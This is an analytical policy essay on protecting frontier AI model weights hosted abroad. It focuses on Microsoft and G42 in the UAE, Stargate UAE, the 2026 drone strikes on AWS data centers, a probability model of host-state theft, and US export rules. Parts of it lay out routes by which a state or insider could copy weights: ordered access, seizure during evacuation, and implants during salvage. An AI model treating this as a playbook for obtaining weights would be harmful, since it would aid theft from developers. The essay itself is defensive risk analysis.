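The UAE government is closer to the company that runs the machines than the German and French governments are to the operators of their sovereign clouds. G42, the country's leading AI company, is in charge of its largest data center project. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An American company that partners with G42 to bring a model to the UAE has to keep the weights from outsiders and also consider what would happen if Sheikh Tahnoun wanted a copy.

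### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A month later he told Reuters that the deal could reach a second phase, in which Microsoft would export crucial AI technology such as model weights. He gave no firm date, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, and the US Commerce Department would have to approve the deal.

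Smith said the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while the model was running, and he thought the promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center that would house the AI chips and weights and that few people could enter. Confidential computing has improved since then, but it still doesn't reliably protect weights from someone with a good laboratory.

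G42 promised to check who was using Microsoft's technology (a practice called "know your customer"), not to let Chinese firms train AI models with it, and to follow American regulations as they changed. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration is a private hearing before people both sides accept as judges, and most countries have promised by treaty to enforce the results. Microsoft said it would therefore not depend on the UAE's courts and could seize G42's assets in many countries.

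The two governments had no direct agreement about such transfers in May 2024, and no US regulation restricted the export of AI models. Each company had to give security assurances to its own government. Smith called the provisions for the Commerce Department's approval "informal." Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing.

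In November 2025, Microsoft gave its own account of the contract, which it calls the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement even though it is between two companies. Microsoft says the agreement ensures that both companies meet or exceed American standards in areas such as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. It also says it consulted both governments and members of Congress from both parties, and changed the draft in response.

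Microsoft lists these topics but not the detailed requirements. The size of the penalties is not public either, and outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft built the vault.

### The export licenses

The US government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024. The license is not public, but unnamed sources described its conditions in Axios' *Scoop*. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Commerce Department's list of restricted parties or under Treasury sanctions. The ban covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and the staff of any organization headquartered in China. The license also prohibited training models at the facility for people from the embargoed countries.

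These conditions were aimed at China and other American rivals. The UAE is not under an American arms embargo, so the conditions did not keep out Emirati officials. It is unclear whether they covered a Chinese citizen living in Dubai and working for an American contractor, although China's intelligence law would oblige that person to help Chinese agencies.

Microsoft received more licenses in September 2025, the first that the Trump administration granted to any company for the UAE. Under earlier licenses, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 accelerators. The new ones allowed the equivalent of another 60,400, enough to nearly quadruple the total. Even the first shipments gave Microsoft more than enough hardware to serve a leading model.

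Microsoft says the 2025 licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but doesn't list them. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith mentions efforts to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, but he gives no details either. The public therefore knows less about the newer conditions, which cover far more computing power, than about the older ones.

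Licenses give the US government considerable power over the companies that need them. Smith said Microsoft was about to run out of computing capacity in the UAE when its approval came, and G42 was still waiting for licenses on November 10, 2025. A company in either position has good reason to take security conditions seriously. But the licenses cover chips and protect weights only indirectly, through rules about the building and who may use it. If the host state broke those rules, the United States could do little more than refuse to send new chips.

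### Which models are in the country

Smith's second phase may have begun without an announcement. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source providers and Microsoft itself. It would not need accelerators there just to forward requests to another country. Taken literally, the statement means that the weights of closed models were already in the UAE.

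But Microsoft doesn't name a model or say where it stores the weights. The sentence could also be a loose description of its whole AI business in the country, part of which may run elsewhere. Microsoft mentions export licenses for chips but none for weights. It may not have needed one, because the Commerce Department had stopped enforcing its rule on weights that May.

The evidence is better for OpenAI, which began to offer processing inside the UAE in August 2026. On November 2 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. According to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026), one of them will give the state oil company ADNOC access to GPT models running on infrastructure inside the country. G42 is a party to that agreement through its subsidiary Inception42, which also agreed to cooperate with OpenAI for five years.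 It is unclear whose machines will run the models or who will hold the keys to the weights.

### Stargate UAE

Much larger deployments could follow at the five-gigawatt campus that the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus, and several US companies will help operate it. Its computing capacity is reserved for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", meaning the transfer of technology to people who should not have it. The two governments also promised to improve customer checks together.

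In 2024 only the companies had an agreement, and these promises partly fill that gap. However, they may not cover a host state that wants a model for itself. An Emirati agency that copied weights for its own use could argue that it had not diverted the technology, since it never left the country or reached a rival of the United States.

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster, is the first phase of the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank as partners in the project. OpenAI doesn't say which partner will administer the servers or what security the servers will have. Even if Americans do all the work that requires a login, G42 will have built the site and will probably know its doors, power supply and cable routes better than the model developer does.

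The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. In September, The Straits Times reported that work on the first phase was likely to continue, though OpenAI had not signed a lease by then. In late October, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still described the campus as planned. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. In early December, it was unclear whether any part of the site was processing users' requests.

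### What the safeguards would stop

If the Emirati government used any of its laws to order G42 to let officials into Microsoft's vault, G42 would break its contract by obeying, and Microsoft could claim a penalty in London. But G42 would have to pay it, because the state is not a party to the contract, and the government could reimburse G42. The state's property abroad is also harder to seize than a company's, because courts usually give states some immunity.

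A financial penalty would probably not deter a state that badly wanted the model. Even a penalty as large as Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 would be about 0.3 percent of the UAE's annual economic output, which Fortune (2025) puts at roughly $540 billion. Arbitrators might also excuse G42 for obeying an order it could not refuse, depending on the contract's wording.

The penalty would work better if G42 or one of its managers acted without the government. A manager who secretly gave a Chinese firm access to Microsoft's machines would put G42's assets in many countries at risk, so the other executives would have a strong reason to prevent it.

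The vault would keep out neighboring tenants and most of G42's technicians, and it would reduce the number of employees worth bribing. But it would not stop a seizure, because police can order a guard to unlock the door or cut through it themselves.

The table gives estimates of how much each safeguard would help on the three routes through the host country. These estimates are judgments based on the published descriptions, and a secret condition could change them.

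| Safeguard | Order from the host state | Physical access | Pressure on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties through arbitration in London | Weak, because the state is not a party | Moderate against G42 acting alone; weak against a seizure | Moderate if G42 applies the pressure; weak if the state does |
| Separate vault | Very weak | Strong against visitors and neighbors; weak against a seizure | Moderate, because fewer people can get in |
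| Ban on personnel with links to China | None | Moderate against China; none against the UAE | Moderate against China; none against the UAE |
| Know-your-customer checks | None | None | None |
| American operator | Moderate, because it can refuse and ask Washington for help | Weak against a seizure | Moderate, though its staff live in the UAE |
| Promises between the governments | Moderate, if they cover the host's own use | The same | Weak, because pressure is hard to prove |

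Know-your-customer checks control who may use the machines as a customer. They can prevent a Chinese company from renting chips under a false name, which was one of Washington's main worries, but they don't block any of the three routes, because someone who steals weights on a drive doesn't need an account.

Having an American operator does the most to protect weights, but the operator needs staff in the country. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, of 40 nationalities, and nearly 100 of the employees are engineers. The company does not say how many of them can reach the machines that hold weights. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners who need a visa to stay, so the government could pressure an engineer by threatening deportation, without accusing anyone of a crime.

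### The strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, objects struck an AWS data center in the UAE and started a fire. AWS said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that the fire department shut off power to the building and its generators, and that AWS was still "awaiting permission to turn the power back on." According to Fortune (2026), Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, including this one. No public report suggests that the strikes exposed any model's weights.

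The need for permission matters to a developer even though no weights leaked. AWS ran the data center, but the emergency services decided whether it had electricity. That was reasonable during a fire, but the same authority would let officials evacuate a building by citing a gas leak, real or not, and keep the operator's staff out until the officials had finished inside.

Cutting the power is fairly safe for the weights because it clears them from the accelerators' memory. The danger is greater if staff flee a damaged building while generators keep the servers on, because the weights stay readable in a hall whose locks and cameras may no longer work. A developer that learns of an evacuation should therefore shut the model down from abroad at once, even if customers could have used it for a few more hours. A timer that erases the weights automatically would also help, because an attack may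 cut the network before the developer can send the shutdown command.

Salvage takes far longer than evacuation. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in mid-September AWS was still working on two of its three UAE zones and replacing damaged infrastructure. AWS said it was working with the relevant authorities. Its buildings had structural damage, and some also had water damage from firefighting. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that cruise missiles also hit the Bahraini site months after the first strikes, so a salvage crew may have to abandon a building more than once.

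Repairing a site like this could bring in structural engineers, insurers' experts, electricians and demolition crews. The operator would have chosen few of them for their trustworthiness around valuable data. One of them could take a drive, and the operator might assume the fire had destroyed it. In its September updates, AWS explained which customer data it could not recover, but it did not account for the drives and machines.

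A stolen encrypted drive is useless to the thief if its key was never in the building. But if an installation keeps its key on site, as a disconnected one must, an attack could leave both the key and the encrypted weights in the wreckage. Destroying the hardware would then be the safest course, but the host state might want to inspect it first as evidence of the attack.

Machines that survive need almost as much care. During months when the operator doesn't fully control a site, someone could open a server and install a device that copies secrets after the next startup. Attestation would not reliably reveal the device, since researchers have forged attestations with cheap equipment. A developer should insist on new servers or an inspection by people it trusts before releasing a key to the site again.

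### Protection from missiles

The UAE began reviewing its data center plans soon after the strikes. Four sources told Reuters that the five-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering underground construction, blast-resistant concrete, jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. They might put facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

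These measures would make the machines safer from Iran, but they could also give the host state more control over them. A data hall inside a mountain may have only one or two entrances, and if it also serves the military, soldiers will probably guard them. A developer's managers might then need the army's permission to visit their servers. Spreading the campus over several locations would limit the damage from a single strike, but a developer that used all of them would have more buildings to protect.

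The location of Stargate UAE creates a similar problem. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Their presence might make the Emirati government more cautious about seizing an American company's property. It also makes the area a target, and Iran attacked the base during the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE itself and showed a map of its supposed location.

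Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, said in November 2026 that data centers "have to be secured as sovereign assets from the first design drawing." According to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), he wants protection to extend to every vendor with remote access to the data centers' systems. That is sensible advice for a country under attack, but a developer that manages its model from California is also a vendor with remote access. If the government decided who could log in during an emergency, it might block the developer's command to erase the weights.

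### The argument over the Gulf agreements

Supporters of these agreements argue that American technology ties the UAE to American rules. In return for chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. G42 also said it would remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its systems. Two supporters spoke for the side that wanted the technology. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, called working with US companies a "strategic commercial decision" that required G42 to follow US export controls. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said the arrangement set a "new 'Gold Standard'" for securing AI models, chips, data and access.

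Smith adds that overly strict controls could push allies toward Chinese technology, according to Semafor. Microsoft would profit from looser controls, but the argument has some merit. If the UAE built its AI industry on Chinese models and chips, American officials would have no licenses to withhold and no operator to question. The United States would lose influence, but American weights would not be at risk because they would not be in the country.

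The supporters' best argument is that the UAE would give up a lot by taking a model. A stolen copy would fall behind within a year or so as developers released better ones, while the UAE would go without new chips and models for much longer. A government that wants AI in its oil company, ministries and schools would normally be better off remaining a customer. This reasoning depends on the United States remaining a reliable supplier. After the American order that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a host state could reasonably wonder whether it might lose access anyway.

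Critics' main fear is that the technology will leak to China. McCaul said in 2024 that he was "concerned the right guardrails are not in place" against Chinese espionage, given the Communist Party's interests in the UAE. A House committee found that year that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 sold its Chinese investments, but Axios cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun took them over, which meant he kept an interest in the same companies. The UAE and China also maintained military ties.

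A promise from G42 offers less protection than one from a company with an independent owner, because Sheikh Tahnoun could share a model with a Chinese partner without involving G42, and Microsoft might have trouble proving that its contract covered him. None of this shows that anyone passed American technology to China.

The UAE could also gain lasting influence over the American companies that depend on it. By 2029 Microsoft will have spent more than $10 billion on data centers and other infrastructure there, and it can't easily move most of that elsewhere. Infobae reports that when OpenAI signed its agreements in Abu Dhabi, it was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors, including the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. An investor of that size could ask in negotiations for a local copy of the newest model, or for Emirati engineers to help run it.

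The UAE is also becoming more dependent on the models. Under another of the November agreements, AI will help officials in Abu Dhabi check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. A pilot for food imports is already running on chips inside the country. As more of its daily work depends on such systems, the government will have more reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer, but also to seize the machines if it expects the developer to switch them off.

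## Is another region one more copy or a different threat?

A developer with ten data centers at home already has ten places where someone could steal its model weights. If it opens an eleventh in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai, it could treat the new region as one more copy, exposed to the same dangers as the others, or as a different threat, because a second government now has power over the weights. These two views can lead to very different estimates of the risk.

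### The yearly risk of a loss

A common-cause compromise is a single failure, such as a stolen administrator credential, that exposes the copies in every region at once. Its yearly probability is c. Each site also has its own ordinary risk, r, from threats such as burglars and bribed technicians. A region abroad adds h, the yearly probability that the host state takes the weights using its own powers or access.

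The weights stay safe only if the developer escapes all of these dangers. If they are independent of each other, the probability of at least one loss in a year at n sites is

P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^n(1 − h)

The formula counts one loss the same as five, which is reasonable because a thief needs only one copy. It leaves out the home state's powers over the weights because opening a region abroad doesn't change those powers.

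Nobody has measured c, r or h. The numbers below are inventions that illustrate the arithmetic. Let c be 2 percent and r 0.2 percent. With ten sites at home and none abroad,

P = 1 − 0.98 × 0.998^10 = 3.94% a year.

About half of this comes from the common-cause compromise and the other half from the ten sites together. The table shows what happens when the developer adds an eleventh site.

| Eleventh site | Yearly probability of a loss | Adds as much as |
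|---|---|---|
| At home | 4.13% | 1 ordinary site |
| Abroad, h = 0.2% | 4.33% | 2 ordinary sites |
| Abroad, h = 1% | 5.09% | 6 ordinary sites |
| Abroad, h = 3% | 7.01% | 16 ordinary sites |

When the probabilities are small, a foreign site adds about as much risk as 1 + h/r ordinary sites, where r is the risk at an ordinary site and h is the additional risk from the host state. If h is no larger than r, the developer can treat the region as one or two more copies. If h is 3 percent and r is 0.2 percent, the region adds about as much risk as 16 ordinary sites (1 + 3/0.2). Nearly all of that risk comes from the host state, so better locks or guards would hardly reduce it.

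The result also depends on how well the developer protects its headquarters. If c were 10 percent, the ten home sites would have a yearly risk of 11.78 percent, and adding the foreign site with h = 3 percent would raise it to 14.60 percent. The increase is still almost three percentage points, but that is only about a quarter of the home sites' risk, compared with more than three quarters when c was 2 percent. A developer with weak security at home should probably fix that first, though the weakness doesn't make the foreign region safer.

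The formula holds c fixed, which may understate the risk of the new region. Engineers need credentials that work there, and its management network has to connect to the developer's other systems. If these credentials and connections raised c from 2 to 2.2 percent, the effect would be about the same as adding another ordinary site.

### Counting countries

Suppose the developer opens a second site in the country where h is 3 percent. If one government decision would expose both sites, the formula includes h only once, and the total rises from 7.01 to 7.20 percent, no more than it would for another site at home. If the second site were instead in another country with the same h, and the two governments decided independently, the total would be 9.98 percent. The developer should therefore assess this part of the risk by the number of jurisdictions rather than the number of sites.

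Counting another region as one more copy makes sense when the threat is a national power. An intelligence agency that has decided to take the model needs only one copy, so a second building gives it a choice of targets but no new motive.

Some of a host country's power is held locally, however. In India, both the national Home Ministry and a state's home department can issue decryption orders, so sites in Mumbai and Chennai are subject to orders from two different state governments as well as from Delhi. A local police chief might also pressure a guard without consulting the national government. If national and local decisions each accounted for half of the 3 percent, a second site would raise the total to 8.60 percent, about halfway between the two results above.

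The number of buildings still matters for ordinary theft. If twenty banks in that country each had an installation on their own premises, the total would be about 10.5 percent even with h counted once. The average r may also not fit every site. A third state's spies might find it easier to recruit staff in the Gulf than in Virginia. If that raised the ordinary risk of a Gulf site to 1 percent, the site would add as much risk as five average sites, even if the host government never accessed the weights.

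Different host states may not act independently either. Suppose a developer has regions in five foreign countries. In nine years out of ten, each government has a 1 percent chance of taking the weights. In the other year, a crisis, perhaps an American ban on foreign access to the model, raises the chance to 20 percent in all five countries. Each country's chance averages 2.9 percent a year.

If the five countries are independent, there is a 13.7 percent chance that at least one of them takes the weights in a given year. Allowing for the shared crisis lowers the average to 11.1 percent, because several thefts would tend to fall in the same year. But the risk is about 5 percent in an ordinary year and 67 percent in a crisis year, so a developer that planned for the average would be badly prepared for the crisis. It would need a way to withdraw the weights from all five countries within hours,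 and it might get no more warning than Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

### A test for a different threat

The formula can make any two regions look alike, because it reduces everything about a government to a single probability. But a developer can respond to a larger amount of ordinary risk by buying more of the same protection, and some risks don't yield to that. Four questions help to tell them apart:

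1. Does the region create a new attacker, or give an existing one a power it did not have?
2. Does a safeguard that works at the developer's other sites fail there?
3. Could secrecy prevent the developer from noticing the loss?
4. Would the developer have no legal way to recover the weights or punish the theft?

A region poses a different threat when the host state's power defeats a safeguard the developer relies on elsewhere. Being subject to another state's power is not enough, since every country has courts and police. Police protection is the simplest example of such a safeguard, because the host's police may be the intruders.

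Secrecy and the lack of a legal remedy make such a threat worse. A developer that doesn't know about a theft will keep sending new models to the same building. If it replaces its model every three months, an agency with secret access for two years could collect eight models. A government that expects no lawsuit or penalty also has less to lose by stealing the weights.

The table applies the test to Britain as an allied host, the UAE as a Gulf host, and China. The answers are judgments based on each country's laws and the published agreements.

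| | Britain | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker or power | Yes; hacking warrants probably cover weights | Yes; the national security adviser also controls G42, which is building the largest site | A new power for an attacker that can already try from abroad |
| Safeguard that fails only there | Partly; police may be the intruders, but a senior judge must approve the warrant | Yes; contract penalties don't bind the state | Yes, nearly all of them |
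| Secrecy | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| No legal recovery | Partly; a tribunal hears complaints | Mostly; arbitration can reach G42 but not the government | Yes |
| Result | Closer to one more copy | Different threat | Different threat |

Britain's result depends mainly on the judicial commissioner, a judge who can refuse a warrant before anyone copies the weights. The result would change if commissioners accepted that Britain's security required its own copy of a leading American model, or if the government could order a developer to keep a decryption key where the government could obtain it.

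A different threat may still be unlikely. If the UAE stole a model, it would risk its supply of chips and future models, so its h may be low for as long as relations are good. The developer can use the test to decide what kind of protection to look for. A treaty might reduce the threat from the Emirati state, and keeping the best model out of the country would reduce it, but more guards would not.

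China fails on every question. The test is more useful for a data center that a Chinese company runs in a third country, because a developer that checks only the host country's laws might miss the operator's duties to China.

Even a friendly host country can pose a different threat. India, where Anthropic already serves Claude, does so on paper, because its decryption law requires secrecy and doesn't provide for a judge's approval or an appeal.

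### Would a thief choose this copy anyway?

Critics of this approach could say that thieves look for the easiest copy rather than spreading their efforts evenly over eleven sites. If an attacker makes one attempt a year and has a 0.5 percent chance of success at each of ten home sites, an eleventh site with the same protection adds no risk. But if the chance at the new site is 3 percent, the attacker goes there, and the developer's total risk rises from 0.5 to 3 percent a year. This is a good objection to adding up the risks of ordinary sites. It also makes one badly protected region more important, because the money spent protecting the other ten sites no longer helps against an attacker who can choose.

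A host government that wants the model might hack the developer's headquarters even without a local copy to seize, so only the risk that the region adds should count toward h. If a state would succeed in 1 percent of years by hacking and in 3 percent with a region on its territory, the region adds about two percentage points. For China, which has capable hackers, much of the risk exists already. A small state that couldn't break into a leading developer from abroad would get nearly all of its opportunity from the region.

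### An unmeasurable number

Nobody can measure h, and counting the years without a known theft would not help much. Suppose closed models had spent 20 country-years abroad (one country-year is one country hosting a model for one year) with no reported theft. Even if h were 14 percent, the chance of seeing no thefts would be about one in twenty. It would take about 300 country-years without a theft to cast the same doubt on an h of 1 percent. A theft under a secret order would not appear in the record.

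The developer still has to decide whether to open the region, and leaving h out of the calculation sets it at zero, which is almost certainly too low. A more practical approach is to ask how large h would have to be to change the decision. With the invented inputs above, a developer that would accept a total risk of 5 percent a year could accept an h of up to 0.9 percent, or about one theft in 110 years. Experts who can't agree on a value for h may still agree on whether a particular country is above or below that threshold.

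They can also divide h into parts. If there is a 10 percent chance that the government decides to take a copy, a 50 percent chance that its officials can reach the running machines, and a 20 percent chance that they finish before the developer erases the weights, h is 1 percent. Dividing h helps because the developer can influence some of these chances more than others, but it can make the estimate look more precise than it is. If each guess could be off by a factor of two, h could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8 percent, which includes every row of the first table.

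### Hosts with little reason to steal

A host that can already use the model, or can download a good open-weight one, may have little reason to steal. The US government wrote a version of this argument into its 2025 export control on weights, which exempted closed models that took less computation to train than it would take to match the best published model. As open models improved, the control would automatically have exempted more closed ones. If a government can download an equally good model, preventing it from copying the closed one protects the developer's business more than anyone's security.

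The argument is weaker for the best models, which are ahead of any that can be downloaded. A state might also want the weights to do things that ordinary access doesn't allow. It could run the model without the developer seeing its requests, remove the safeguards that make the model refuse to help with cyberattacks, or search for hidden weaknesses before letting its ministries depend on it.

Access can also end. A host has the least reason to steal while the service is reliable and more reason when it expects to lose it, as in the crisis year of the five-country example. Good access therefore lowers h in most years, but the developer can rely on it less in the years when h is highest.

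### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed official attempt to decide which countries could receive weights was the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

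*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three tiers of countries. The top tier had 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The bottom tier had countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The middle tier had nearly everyone else, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

The rule required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. CSIS puts the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times its figure for GPT-4. Published weights were exempt. CSIS warned that this gave middle-tier countries a reason to favor open models, including Chinese ones.

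Under the BIS (2025) rule, where a company was headquartered mattered more than where it kept the weights. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could hold weights in a middle-tier country without applying for a license, if the facility met certain security conditions. A company based in a middle-tier country would normally not get a license. So OpenAI could have run its own model in Abu Dhabi, but officials would probably have refused G42 a license for the weights.

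The conditions for the facility were strict:

- Weights had to be on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data.
- The company had to limit how fast information could leave through every interface that could reach the weights. If someone could extract them in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined one, such as an inference service.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the site met the US government's security controls for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.
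- The server area could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The company had to vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires a speed of about half a megabit per second. Almost any region with a useful number of customers would exceed that speed, so in practice the rule would have required a narrow interface nearly everywhere. Such an interface is sensible protection against a remote thief, but not against someone inside the building.

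Like the conditions on Microsoft's chips in the UAE, these were mainly about China and other embargoed states, so they did not exclude a former Emirati intelligence officer. The condition most relevant to the host-state problem required procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips." BIS did not say whether this included seizure by the local government, or how a company should prevent it.

The rule also required companies to analyze the probability and consequences of an attack on their data centers. It gave them no starting numbers, so each company would have had to make its own guess at something like h.

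### What the tiers measured

CSIS noted that the top tier left out several loyal allies, including Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. It inferred that the US government wanted countries whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, and doubted whether the others could keep chips from reaching China. That is a reasonable way to grade countries if the main danger is smuggling.

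The tier list is a poor guide to h. Its top tier identified governments that Washington trusted not to pass on American technology, but such a government may still want a copy of a model for itself. A country can be excellent at stopping smugglers and still have broad surveillance laws and a capable intelligence service, as Britain does. According to CSIS, Switzerland was in the middle tier because of its neutrality, which is very weak evidence of whether Swiss officials would seize a model.

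The rule did treat countries as units for chips. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier. These caps would have limited how much a company depended on one host, but they would have done almost nothing to protect weights. A thief needs only one copy of a company's best model, and 7 percent of a large company's chips can hold many copies.

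Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, and had until January 2026 to meet the conditions for storing weights. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status."

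### After the tiers

The administration first dealt with countries one at a time. According to Mondaq (2026), its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of chip users.

By February 2026, Commerce had drafted a general rule with stricter requirements for larger projects. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators would have received quick approval. Larger orders would have needed advance permission and inspections by American officials. For clusters of 200,000 or more, the host government would also have had to give security assurances, and the operators would have had to invest in American data centers.

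Commerce denied that it was bringing back the old rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March. It was about hardware. The number of accelerators would have been an odd basis for protecting weights, since 1,000 of them can hold dozens of copies of a one-terabyte model.

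The Diffusion Rule's replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally ended the earlier rule and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a license for any data center that gives such companies more than the equivalent of about 750 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

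The new rule still treats countries differently. About 40 already needed licenses for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that group, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." BIS can add more countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies are exempt in the five new countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). For the UAE, Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

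The grading is again based on chip diversion. A supplier may now need a license to ship accelerators to a Malaysian operator, but no published control specific to weights applies to the model that would run on them. Congress has concentrated on hardware too. Mondaq describes three bills that a House committee passed in 2026, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment.

Commerce can presumably still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June. But other developers can't learn from a letter about one model which countries the government considers safe for their weights, so a developer choosing between Malaysia and Germany has to make that judgment itself.

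### Grading a country for weights

The most relevant research, a series of papers Brookings announced in August 2026, is unfinished. Over nine months, the series is meant to build a framework for comparing risks across countries and types of computing work. The researchers plan to estimate how likely and severe different threats are, and to map how governments' legal powers vary from close allies to adversaries. They expect the risk to depend on whether an American or a foreign company operates the site, what work the site does, and how closely the host's aims match America's.

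This is a better starting point than the tiers because it separates the country from the operator and the workload. A region that serves a small model to hospitals could get a different grade from one in the same country that runs a developer's newest model.

The Brookings work may be less useful for inference regions because Brookings is most concerned about sites where companies develop frontier models, including those that run models for research, and less about sites that serve customers. Alignment with American objectives also may not predict h well, since a government can support American policy on China and still want its own copy of a model in case Washington cuts off its access. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let it build. Brookings says, however, that its publications represent only their authors'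 views.

Developers could also adapt the transfer impact assessment used in European data protection. Before sending customer records to another country, a company can write down which laws there would reach the records, how officials use those laws, and whether encryption or a contract would still protect the data. To write a similar assessment for weights, a developer would have to examine the host country's actual powers, which played little part in the American tiers.

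An assessment for model weights would need a different standard for passing. An assessment for customer records can accept that police will sometimes obtain a proper warrant, because each warrant usually exposes only a few people, but one proper warrant for weights could expose the entire model. Encryption also protects weights less, because they have to be readable while the model runs.

Another option, recommended by the think tank IFP, is for the US government's AI export program to favor cloud services run by American companies over chip sales in countries that are not close allies. An American operator can check its customers and cut off their access, whereas a seller loses control once the chips leave. This approach works well against misuse and smuggling, but less well against a host state that can copy the weights or order local staff to help.

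### The attackers in a security promise

Without an official grading, customers and governments rely largely on developers' promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

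Whether a promise of this kind applies to a foreign region depends on which attackers it covers. A company that commits to stopping criminals and dishonest employees has promised to keep r low and reduce part of c. A commitment to withstand network attacks by foreign intelligence services would reduce c further. Neither commitment covers officials who enter the building with a valid order, or a technician legally required to help them. A framework that excludes state attacks, or considers only remote ones, therefore contains no commitment about h.

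A promise to resist all states would be hard to keep abroad, since even RAND's high-security design depends on restricting physical access. A more credible commitment would be for the developer to list the countries where it will not place its most capable model and specify who must approve exceptions. Without such a commitment, a developer could meet all its published security targets and still add as much risk as sixteen ordinary sites by opening one region where h is 3 percent.
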